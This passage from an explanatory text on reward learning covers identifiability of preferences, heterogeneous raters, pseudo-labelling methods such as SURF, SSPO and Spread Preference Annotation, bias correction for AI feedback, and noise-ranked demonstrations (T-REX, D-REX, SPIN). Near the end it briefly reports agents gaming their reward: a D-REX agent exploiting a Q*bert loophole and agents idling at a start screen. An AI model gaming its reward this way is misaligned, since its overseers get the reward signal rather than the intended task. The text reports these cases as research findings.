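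Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a general test. Let $f(r)$ be what an unlimited amount of data would show if the true reward were $r$, and $g(r)$ the result a developer wants, such as the best policy. The data is sufficient if

$$f(r') = f(r) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r') = g(r)$$

In other words, every reward that fits the data must lead to the same result.

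By this test, noisy comparisons can be better than perfect ones. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of either 1, 2 and 0 or 1, 10 and 0. An error-free labeller ranks them B, A, C in both cases, so the labels are identical. But with $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses B 67% of the time in the first case and more than 99.9% in the second. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers B to A 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so these percentages reveal the size of the reward difference. This works only if the errors have exactly the assumed form and each pair has enough labels to measure the percentage. Random label flips, for example, make the difference look smaller than it is.

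Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data they studied are enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data was collected, but they may not be enough in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y the other half, and a learner observes how often an expert takes it. The expert's choice depends only on the average reward, so rewards of 1 for X and 1 for Y fit as well as 3 and −1. If the action always leads to Y in the new environment, the learner cannot tell whether the action is worth 1 or −1. Comparisons between short clips can show how X and Y differ in reward, but they give no information about outcomes that cannot happen in the training environment.

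### Goals and errors in behaviour

Someone who answers the question about water with "YES, water is wet." may prefer full sentences, or may have meant to follow the instruction and missed half of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish goals from mistakes like this.

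They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, habits and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, and the proof assumes the best case, in which the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly. Every reward is compatible with $\pi$, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into $\pi$. The table shows five explanations of a person who usually follows instructions but sometimes slips.

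| Planner and reward | What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| $(p,\,R)$, the intended explanation | To follow instructions | Tries to, and sometimes slips |
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the goal |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what they do, slips included | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | To avoid doing what they do | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
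| $(-p,\,-R)$ | To disobey instructions | Works against their own goals, and sometimes slips |

The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations degenerate. These explanations are absurd, but they predict the same behaviour as the intended explanation in every situation, so watching the person for longer cannot rule them out.

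The usual remedy, choosing the simplest explanation that fits, does not rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to any such program produces $\pi$, so no explanation can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The degenerate explanations consist of $\pi$ plus a few symbols, so they are close to the minimum length. The explanation in the last row differs from the intended one by two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

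They also argue, without proving it, that the intended explanation is far more complex than the degenerate ones. An explanation people would accept has to specify how far each action falls short of the person's goals, including details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and nobody has found a simple rule for it. The conjecture could still be false, because if people really do form goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might work the same way, and the intended explanation would then be among the simplest. Even then, it would be at most a few symbols shorter than its negated version, and a difference that small depends on the choice of programming language.

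A person's statement of what they want is also behaviour, and it is evidence about their goal only if we assume that they are honest and know their own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. They do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes and so must share assumptions of this kind.

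Without labels, the possible loss is large. If one of two responses has a reward of 1 and the other −1, and no available information distinguishes them, choosing at random earns one point less on average than choosing the better response. That is half the worst possible loss, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

Preference labels need a normative assumption too, because choosing a response is also behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better response more often than the worse one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) instead gives each rater $k$ a reliability $\alpha_k$, which is negative for someone who tends to choose the worse response:

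$$P_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

The labels depend only on the product of a rater's reliability and the reward difference. Suppose two raters usually agree and a third usually picks the opposite. Reliabilities of 1, 1 and −1 with reward $r$ fit the labels exactly as well as −1, −1 and 1 with reward $-r$. To choose between these explanations, the developer has to make another assumption, for instance that most raters are reliable.

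### People who want different things

A dataset can mix labels from people with different preferences, even when every label is honest. Suppose half of users have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have −1, −2 and 0. In every pair, one half picks a response as often as the other half rejects it, so each response wins 50% of the time. The labels would look the same if nobody had any preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses this kind of example to prove that one comparison per user cannot identify the mix of preferences, however many users there are.

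Asking each user to choose the best of three responses gives a different result:

| Users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 1, 2, 0 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Rewards −1, −2, 0 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| Half of each | 24.5% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| No preference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A is rarely anyone's favourite, so the mixed group picks it less often than indifferent users would. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem to show that, with unlimited users, one choice per user among three or more responses can identify the full distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the responses vary enough in those features. It also requires that the responses a user sees do not depend on that user's preferences. This is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts to labellers at random, but less so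 when users write their own.

Three-way choices are not always enough if the items are a fixed list, each with its own score. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) describes two different groups of users whose rankings of any three items have identical statistics. Such cases may be unusual, since *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) finds that they rarely occur with three items and two types of user in known proportions.

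The alternative is to collect many comparisons from each user. The number needed grows with the number of features in the reward, which makes this impractical for a detailed reward model.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea on artificial users. Each user had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and made one choice. The method alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate policy for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best policy predicted preferences with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after training on pairs. Policies trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap. Some of the gain may also come from the fact that a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

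A developer who wants a single policy for everyone might settle for maximising the average reward across users, but pairwise labels do not identify that average either. Suppose 60% of users find A two points better than B, and 40% find B four points better than A. B is better by 0.4 points on average, but 54% of labels favour A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO ranks responses by Borda count, meaning how often each would beat the others, instead of by average reward. With more than three types of user, any loss that reliably finds the policy with the highest average reward must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

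Disagreement does not even show that people differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare explanations for the same labels and show which extra questions would separate them. For a pair on which labels split evenly, three extreme cases are:

| Explanation | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
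| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary datasets record only what the first column measures. The three cases call for different responses: averaging out the noise, training different policies for different users, or asking a better question. Asking some raters the same question twice identifies the firm camps, and letting raters abstain identifies the missing preferences. The calculation for repeated questions assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's views, so a rater who repeats a remembered answer would look more certain than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial data.

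### Recovering a policy without the reward

Much of this ambiguity concerns the reward, but a developer may only need a policy. All five explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's table predict the same behaviour, so a policy that imitates the person works equally well under any of them, though it also copies the person's mistakes. The developer has to separate goals from errors when the policy must do better than the person or work in a new setting.

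A policy can sometimes improve on the recorded behaviour even when trained with the wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained policies on fixed recordings of a simulated robot that has to hop forward without falling. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than both the recorded behaviour and a policy that imitated it, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward. The researchers saw similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

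In a small grid world that illustrates this, an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended as soon as the agent touched the lava, but could continue indefinitely if it stayed at the key. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings are usually pessimistic, so they assign low value to situations the recordings do not cover. Because the recordings do not cover what happens after an early ending, the policy learns to go to the key, where recordings continue, whether the reward is zero, random or negated.

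The result is consistent with the objection about negated rewards because the preference did affect the data. Ending a recording at the lava marked it as a failure. Li and colleagues' guarantee requires a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm. It also requires that policies that stay within the recorded situations and do well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one. More varied recordings can worsen a policy trained on the wrong reward, because they add bad ways to stay within the recorded situations. Li and colleagues caution that even the correct reward may not produce the right policy if the recordings favour behaviour the user does not want.

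## A few labels and many unlabelled responses

A developer cannot tell from unlabelled responses alone which are better, but a few labels may be enough to judge many responses if good and bad ones differ in a consistent way. *Pseudo-labelling* relies on this consistency. The developer trains a model on the labelled pairs, uses it to label more pairs, keeps the labels predicted with high confidence, and trains on the original and new labels together, often for several rounds.

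### Training on a model's own labels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, applied pseudo-labelling to simulated robots. They started from PEBBLE, a method that fits a reward model to comparisons of short clips and trains the policy on its scores. A robot in training constantly produces recordings, so unlabelled pairs of clips cost nothing. For each pair, the reward model predicts which clip is better. If $c$ is its confidence in that prediction, the loss is

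$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[c>\tau]\,(-\log c)\big]$$

The threshold $\tau$ was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, so training ignored any pair on which the reward model was less certain.

A pseudo-labelled pair gives the model no new information by itself. Pseudo-labelling rounds the model's confidence, say 99%, up to a target of 100%, so training slightly strengthens the model's existing prediction. Without the rounding, the target would equal the prediction and the gradient would be zero. Any benefit comes from the effect on similar pairs, whose scores also change and may then pass the threshold too. This spreads correct labels if similar clips really are similarly good.

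Park and colleagues also cut both clips in a pair to a shorter, randomly chosen length and kept the label. The reward model labels the full clips but trains on the cut ones. Its predictions may be less certain for the cut clips, which would give it more to learn.

In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 labelled comparisons to match a policy trained on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF matched such a policy on four of six robot-arm tasks. In a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance. The labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so these experiments did not test how SURF performs when the initial labels contain mistakes.

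### Labels from the policy's implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO can label new pairs without a separate reward model, because its implicit rewards already rank responses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used this to extend 2,000 labelled pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. They trained Mistral 7B on these pairs with DPO, then ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the current policy $\pi_{i-1}$ wrote two responses to every prompt and preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

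$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before any preference training. The response with the higher implicit reward became the preferred one, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting preference pairs.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 itself. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

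| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| DPO on 3.3% of the labels | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr, with all the labels | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| New pairs labelled by prompting the policy as a judge | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| New pairs labelled by PairRM, an external reward model | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| New pairs labelled by implicit reward | 15.4% | 21.1% |

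Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM did worse because it stayed fixed while the policy's responses moved away from its training data, whereas the implicit reward changes with the policy. However, they did not compare the implicit reward with a reward model updated in each round.

The choice of $\pi_{\text{init}}$ affects the win rate. In the second round, ranking responses by the log-ratio between the current policy and the initial model gave a length-controlled win rate of 15.1%. Using the previous round's policy in place of the initial model gave 13.7%, and ranking by probability alone gave 12.8%. A response may be probable only because it is common, whereas the log-ratio measures what preference training has changed.

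### Single responses and a reward threshold

Many organisations have large collections of prompts with one example response each. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proposed SSPO, a method for adding such data to a few labelled pairs. SSPO labels each single response as good or bad by comparing the response's score with a threshold.

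The score is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, multiplied by a constant:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

This score comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. Training on the labelled pairs raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. SSPO then estimates how the scores of each group are distributed, with densities $p_w$ for preferred and $p_l$ for rejected responses, and picks the threshold $\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest:

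$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_\delta\;\left[q\int_{-\infty}^{\delta}p_w(r)\,dr + (1-q)\int_{\delta}^{\infty}p_l(r)\,dr\right]$$

The first integral is the share of good responses below the threshold, and the second is the share of bad responses above it. The constant $q$ is the assumed proportion of good responses in the unpaired data. Suppose the scores of good and bad responses are normally distributed with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. With $q=0.5$, the best threshold is 0 and misclassifies 16% of responses. With $q=0.9$, the best threshold falls to about −1.1, so more responses count as good.

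SSPO raises the score $r$ of a response labelled good by adding $-\log\sigma(r-\hat\delta)$ to the loss, and lowers the score of one labelled bad by adding $-\log\sigma(\hat\delta-r)$. Unlike SURF, it keeps every pseudo-label, and its gradient is largest for responses close to the threshold $\hat\delta$, where the labels are least reliable. The gradient weight is 0.5 for a response at the threshold and 0.05 for one three points away, before multiplying by the constants that apply to both.

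Using one threshold for all prompts also assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, which preference labels do not ensure. Some prompts have predictable answers, which get a high average probability even when they are mediocre.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues proved that a threshold can separate all the preferred responses in the labelled data from all the rejected ones with high probability. The proof assumes that the scores in each group are independent draws from a distribution with thin tails, and that preferred responses score higher on average. It also needs the two averages, $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$, to be far enough apart. For $n$ labelled pairs and a failure probability of at most $\alpha$, there must be distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ with

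$$\mu_l + t_1 \le \mu_w - t_2 \quad\text{and}\quad n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right)\le\alpha$$

where $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_w$ measure the spread of the scores.

This condition is demanding. With 611 pairs, normally distributed scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. With 6,113 pairs they must be about ten apart, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain an exception. In the example with means of 1 and −1, the gap is only two standard deviations, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also covers only the labelled pairs, so it does not show that the threshold correctly sorts responses from another dataset.

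#### From labelled to pseudo-labelled data

Early in training, the two groups' scores overlap heavily and the threshold is unreliable. SSPO therefore starts with only the labelled loss and shifts weight to the pseudo-labelled loss as training continues:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}, \qquad \gamma = \max\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\; e^{-\lambda s}\right)$$

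Here $s$ counts training steps, $\lambda$ is the decay rate, and $n_L$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of labelled pairs and unpaired responses. The main experiments used 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a collection of example conversations. With 611 labelled pairs, the weight on the labelled data could fall as low as 2.9%.

#### How much the pseudo-labels contribute

In the paper's main result, SSPO with 1% of UltraFeedback beat every baseline given 10%. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral 7B, including two baselines from the paper's appendix that simply imitate all the UltraChat responses.

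| Method | Uses UltraChat responses | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| KTO | No | 16.4% | 18.8% |
| Spread Preference Annotation | No | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO plus imitation | Yes | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| DPO plus imitation | Yes | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | Yes | 26.7% | 30.0% |

DPO plus imitation treats every UltraChat response as good, without a threshold or pseudo-labels, and comes within 0.5 points of SSPO. Most of SSPO's lead over the other baselines therefore comes from the extra responses. In a case study from the paper that fits this explanation, the SSPO-trained model answers a question about sewing on a button with a list of supplies and numbered steps, as a similar UltraChat response does.

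The main result also depends on the model and the measure. With Llama 3 8B, SSPO reached 14.8% with 1% of the labels, below KTO's 16.7% with 10%. With Mistral, SSPO's raw win rate with 1% of the labels was 18.1%, slightly below Spread Preference Annotation's 18.7% with 10%. SSPO improved with more labels, reaching 20.7% with Llama 3 at 10% and 32.4% with Mistral on all of UltraFeedback.

Other ablations changed the results only moderately. With Mistral and 10% of the labels, values of $q$ from 0.1 to 0.9 gave win rates between 25.6% and 30.0%, and 0.5 was best. Replacing the schedule with a constant weight of 0.5 lowered the win rate by 0.7 points.

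An artificial task gives more direct evidence that the pseudo-labels help. GPT-2 had to learn that the shortest word in a prompt was the preferred response. With 100 labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired words, SSPO ranked 96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 85% for DPO. Pseudo-labelling is best suited to tasks like this, where good and bad responses differ in one simple property. But SSPO also scored 76% with ten labelled pairs, half of them reversed. Such labels contain no reliable information about which word is better, so this result must partly reflect chance, tuning or what GPT-2 already represented.

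### Scoring new responses and prompts

A reward model can also use unlabelled data by scoring new responses to new prompts, as InstructGPT's did. This matters most when labels are few, which is also when an explicit reward model can be easier to learn than a DPO policy.

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, separated the effects of new responses and new prompts. They call both *out-of-preference data*, meaning data outside the labelled pairs. They distinguish three sources of error in a trained policy: mistakes in the learned reward, too few responses to each prompt, and too few prompts. Collecting unlabelled data can reduce the last two, but not the first.

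One study compared DPO with two methods that used a reward model fitted to the same labels. One method optimised the policy over all possible responses to the labelled prompts, and the other did the same for a larger set of new prompts. In a small task with four possible responses, the study used 20 labelled pairs and 200 new prompts. The reward model ranked only 60% to 80% of its training pairs correctly, but the new prompts still improved the policy, even when the policy had the same useful features as the reward model.

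In a harder task with neural networks, ten possible responses and 50 labelled pairs, both reward-model methods did much better than DPO. Using 100 new prompts gave better results than using the labelled prompts alone, but adding more made little further difference. This 2023 experiment used artificial problems in which the policy could average over every response exactly, which a language model cannot do.

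Newer results with language models are less clear. Lee and colleagues compared Spread Preference Annotation with semi-supervised reward modelling, which trains a reward model on its own confident labels. With 1% of UltraFeedback, reward modelling did worse on Mistral (14.9% against 18.2%) and better on Llama 3 (14.9% against 13.4%). Both methods used new responses, so the comparison, unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, does not isolate the value of those responses.

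### Labels from a second model

The labels can also come from a different model that has never seen the task's preferences. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Gemini, Google's model for text and images, to label recordings of a simulated robot arm. Their method, PLARE, shows Gemini the first, middle and last frames of two clips with a short description of the task. Gemini first describes and compares the clips, then uses that description to choose one or declare a tie. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about ten hours.

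PLARE trains the policy on these labels with the regret-based loss for sequences of actions, without a reward model. Luu and colleagues compared it with a method that fits a reward model to the same labels and then uses reinforcement learning on the fixed recordings. The table shows success rates, and its last row gives the accuracy of Gemini's labels.

| | Open drawer | Sweep into hole | Slide plate | Open door | Average |
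|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 61.5% | 49.3% | 39.1% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| Reward model, Gemini's labels | 67.4% | 65.1% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| PLARE, Gemini's labels | 84.9% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Direct fitting, correct labels | 87.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |
| Accuracy of Gemini's labels | 70.0% | 69.4% | 80.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Direct fitting did better on average here, but this does not contradict the advantage that Li and colleagues found, because the policy could not try anything new and the reward model had only existing recordings to score. Luu and colleagues also note that the reward-model method was designed for a robot that keeps collecting data, and may need more tuning for fixed recordings.

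PLARE was tuned in two ways to handle wrong labels. Removing ties raised the success rate on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 5.2 points. The other change was to choose a separate rate for each task of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and makes it harder to memorise individual labels. With the ties left in and one dropout rate for all tasks, PLARE still averaged 65.7%, so tuning does not account for its whole lead.

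The error rate alone does not predict how much performance drops. About 30% of Gemini's labels were wrong on both the drawer-opening task and the task of sweeping into the hole, but PLARE scored only 2 points below training with correct labels on the first and 18.5 points below on the second. The drop may have been larger on the sweeping task because Gemini's mistakes there followed a pattern that the policy could learn.

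### When retraining confirms a mistake

Suppose people prefer short answers to long ones 60% of the time, and a developer collects five such comparisons. There is a 32% chance that most of them favour the long answer. If they do, a model fitted to them could label 1,000 new pairs in favour of long answers. If the original labels split three to two, the dataset would then contain 1,003 labels for long answers and two for short ones. These pseudo-labels make the mistaken preference look certain, a failure known as *confirmation bias*. Collecting 1,000 new labels from people would almost certainly have exposed the mistake.

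A confidence threshold removes uncertain labels, but a model retrained on its own mistaken labels becomes confident in them, so the threshold no longer removes them. SURF has some protection because it continues to collect new labels during training, choosing pairs on which three reward models disagree. It would miss a mistake that all three share.

Spread Preference Annotation uses a target probability of 90% instead of 100% for the 10% of pairs whose labels it is least confident in. Because the model being trained started from the one that labelled the pairs, Kim and colleagues measure confidence with a modified model that exaggerates the changes training has made so far. These steps raised the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%. But the modified model is built from the same policies, so it is likely to share their systematic errors.

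Their results show signs of such an error. Before preference training, the length-controlled win rate was higher than the raw one, and afterwards it was lower, which suggests that the answers had become longer. Between the second and third rounds, the raw win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1% while the length-controlled one fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. This fall is smaller than the variation between different sets of 2,000 labels, so it may be due to chance.

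SSPO's schedule lets the model learn a ranking from the labelled pairs before pseudo-labels dominate training. Lee and colleagues also argue that random errors in the pseudo-labels partly cancel. They report that the scores of preferred and rejected responses separate during training, but the loss is designed to separate them, so this does not show that the pseudo-labels are right. PLARE avoids the loop because Gemini labels all the pairs before training starts, so the labels can contain Gemini's mistakes but not the policy's.

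### Measuring the labelling model's bias

A small set of trusted labels can do more than start the process. If the labelling model also labels those pairs, the differences show where it is biased. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, used this to correct the DPO loss. With $n$ pairs labelled by people and $N$ labelled by a model, their corrected loss is, in its simplest form,

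$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_N^{\text{model}} - \big(\mathcal{L}_n^{\text{model}} - \mathcal{L}_n^{\text{human}}\big)$$

The term in brackets estimates how much the model's labels distort the loss. If the two sets of responses come from different policies, the method also reweights the human-labelled pairs to match the pairs without human labels.

Suppose people choose the longer answer 40% of the time and the model chooses it 70% of the time. Mixing 100 human labels with 10,000 model labels gives a rate of 69.7%, so the human labels have almost no effect. The correction subtracts the 30-point difference measured on the 100 shared pairs and recovers 40%, apart from sampling error. In tests on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, Xia and colleagues found that their corrected methods did nearly as well as training on clean labels for all pairs. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports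 a similar result for image generation, with the largest gains where the model's labels agreed least with people's.

The correction is imprecise because it relies on a difference measured on few pairs. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that methods which remove all the bias generally leave an error of at least $S/n$ in each training gradient, however many pairs a model labels. $S$ is the part of the variation in the human-labelled gradients that the model's labels on the same pairs cannot predict.

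They therefore accept some bias when this reduces the total error. If $B$ is the size of the bias that the model's labels cause in the gradient, the best weight on the correction, with unlimited model labels, is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

and the mean squared error falls from $S/n$ to $a^*S/n$. Take $S=1$ and 100 human labels. For a good labelling model with $B=0.05$, the weight is 0.2 and the error falls from 0.01 to 0.002. For a poor one with $B=0.5$, the weight is 0.96 and the error barely changes. With 10,000 human labels, even the good model's bias is worth correcting almost fully, because the measured difference is now precise.

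Frankel and colleagues applied this to reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning, including DPO training of Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback. They report better results than earlier methods when human labels are scarce. In practice the bias is unknown, so the method has to estimate it from the same few human labels. It is harder to tell a good labelling model from a biased one when there are fewer labels.

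## Rankings that come from how the data was made

Pseudo-labelling needs a few trusted labels to start from, but sometimes a developer can do without them because the way the data was made suggests which of two responses is better. For example, if someone adds random errors to a robot's behaviour, the recording with more errors is probably worse. A developer can use this knowledge to tell a reward from its negative, which is impossible with only pairs sampled from a single policy.

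### Ranking recordings by added noise

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts from demonstrations with known ranks. It takes a short clip from each of two demonstrations and trains a reward model to give a higher total reward to the clip from the higher-ranked one. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for clips labelled by people. T-REX then trains a policy with reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

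A policy that imitates demonstrations rarely performs much better than the demonstrations themselves. T-REX can outperform them because its reward model learns what distinguishes better demonstrations from worse ones, and the policy can extend those differences beyond the best demonstration. With 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four, but it scored zero in the eighth game, Hero.

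Recordings can also be ranked by the order in which an agent made them, if the agent improved with practice. On simulated robots, this order worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. The order is only roughly right, but in a separate test on a hopping robot, T-REX still worked when about 15% of the pairs were ranked wrongly.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, found a way to create the ranks from unranked demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, has five steps:

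1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Run this imitator at several noise levels. At noise level $\varepsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.
3. Rank the new recordings by noise level, with the least noisy ones first.
4. Train a reward model on this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a policy on the reward model with reinforcement learning.

The ranking depends on the assumption that more noise makes behaviour worse. Suppose the imitator picks the best action with probability $q$, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is

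$$T\,\big[1 - q(1-\varepsilon)\big]$$

With $q = 0.6$ and 1,000 steps, that is 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 1,000 when every action is random. The formula ignores how one mistake leads to others and how serious each one is. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance did fall fairly steadily as noise increased, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. The ranking also fails if the imitator is no better than random, and it would be backwards if the demonstrator were worse than random.

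Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which the learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. If $J(\pi^*)$ is the expected return of the best policy and $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the average return of the demonstrations, the condition is

$$J(\pi^*) - J_{\text{demo}} > d + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

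Here $e$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $d$ is the largest difference between the trained policy and the best policy in the total discounted amount of any feature. With $e = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 1$, the demonstrator must fall short of the best policy by more than three points. The theorem therefore requires both a demonstrator with enough room for improvement and an accurate learned reward, but it does not show that ranking by noise produces such a reward.

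D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The table shows results for the seven Atari games, with the best of three training runs for D-REX. The last column shows results for an agent whose only reward was one point for every step it survived.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
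| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

A reward of one point per step doesn't measure how well the agent plays, but it was enough to beat the best demonstration in three games, because an agent that loses usually stops collecting points. It failed in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing. D-REX learned to play both, so its ranking added information there. D-REX's Q*bert score is weaker evidence, because the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

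For each Atari game, D-REX also added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these, the reward model often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. These extra rankings are in effect preference labels, although they took very little work. *PROF* (2025) uses the noise assumption to choose among reward functions that a language model writes as code, favouring those that score expert recordings above noisy copies.

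### Preferring example answers to the model's own

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied a similar idea to text. Their method, SPIN, starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example answers. It assumes that an example answer is better than the model's own answer to the same prompt. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt, and the new policy trains on the loss

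$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the example answer. This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, and with the previous round's policy as the reference. SPIN has no separate reward model. After each round, the new policy writes new answers and the process repeats.

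To see where this leads, suppose someone has to guess which of two answers came from the examples. If $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of example answers, the probability that it was $y_1$ is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with a "reward" that measures how much more common an answer is in the data than in the model's output. If the policy can represent the solution, the next policy is

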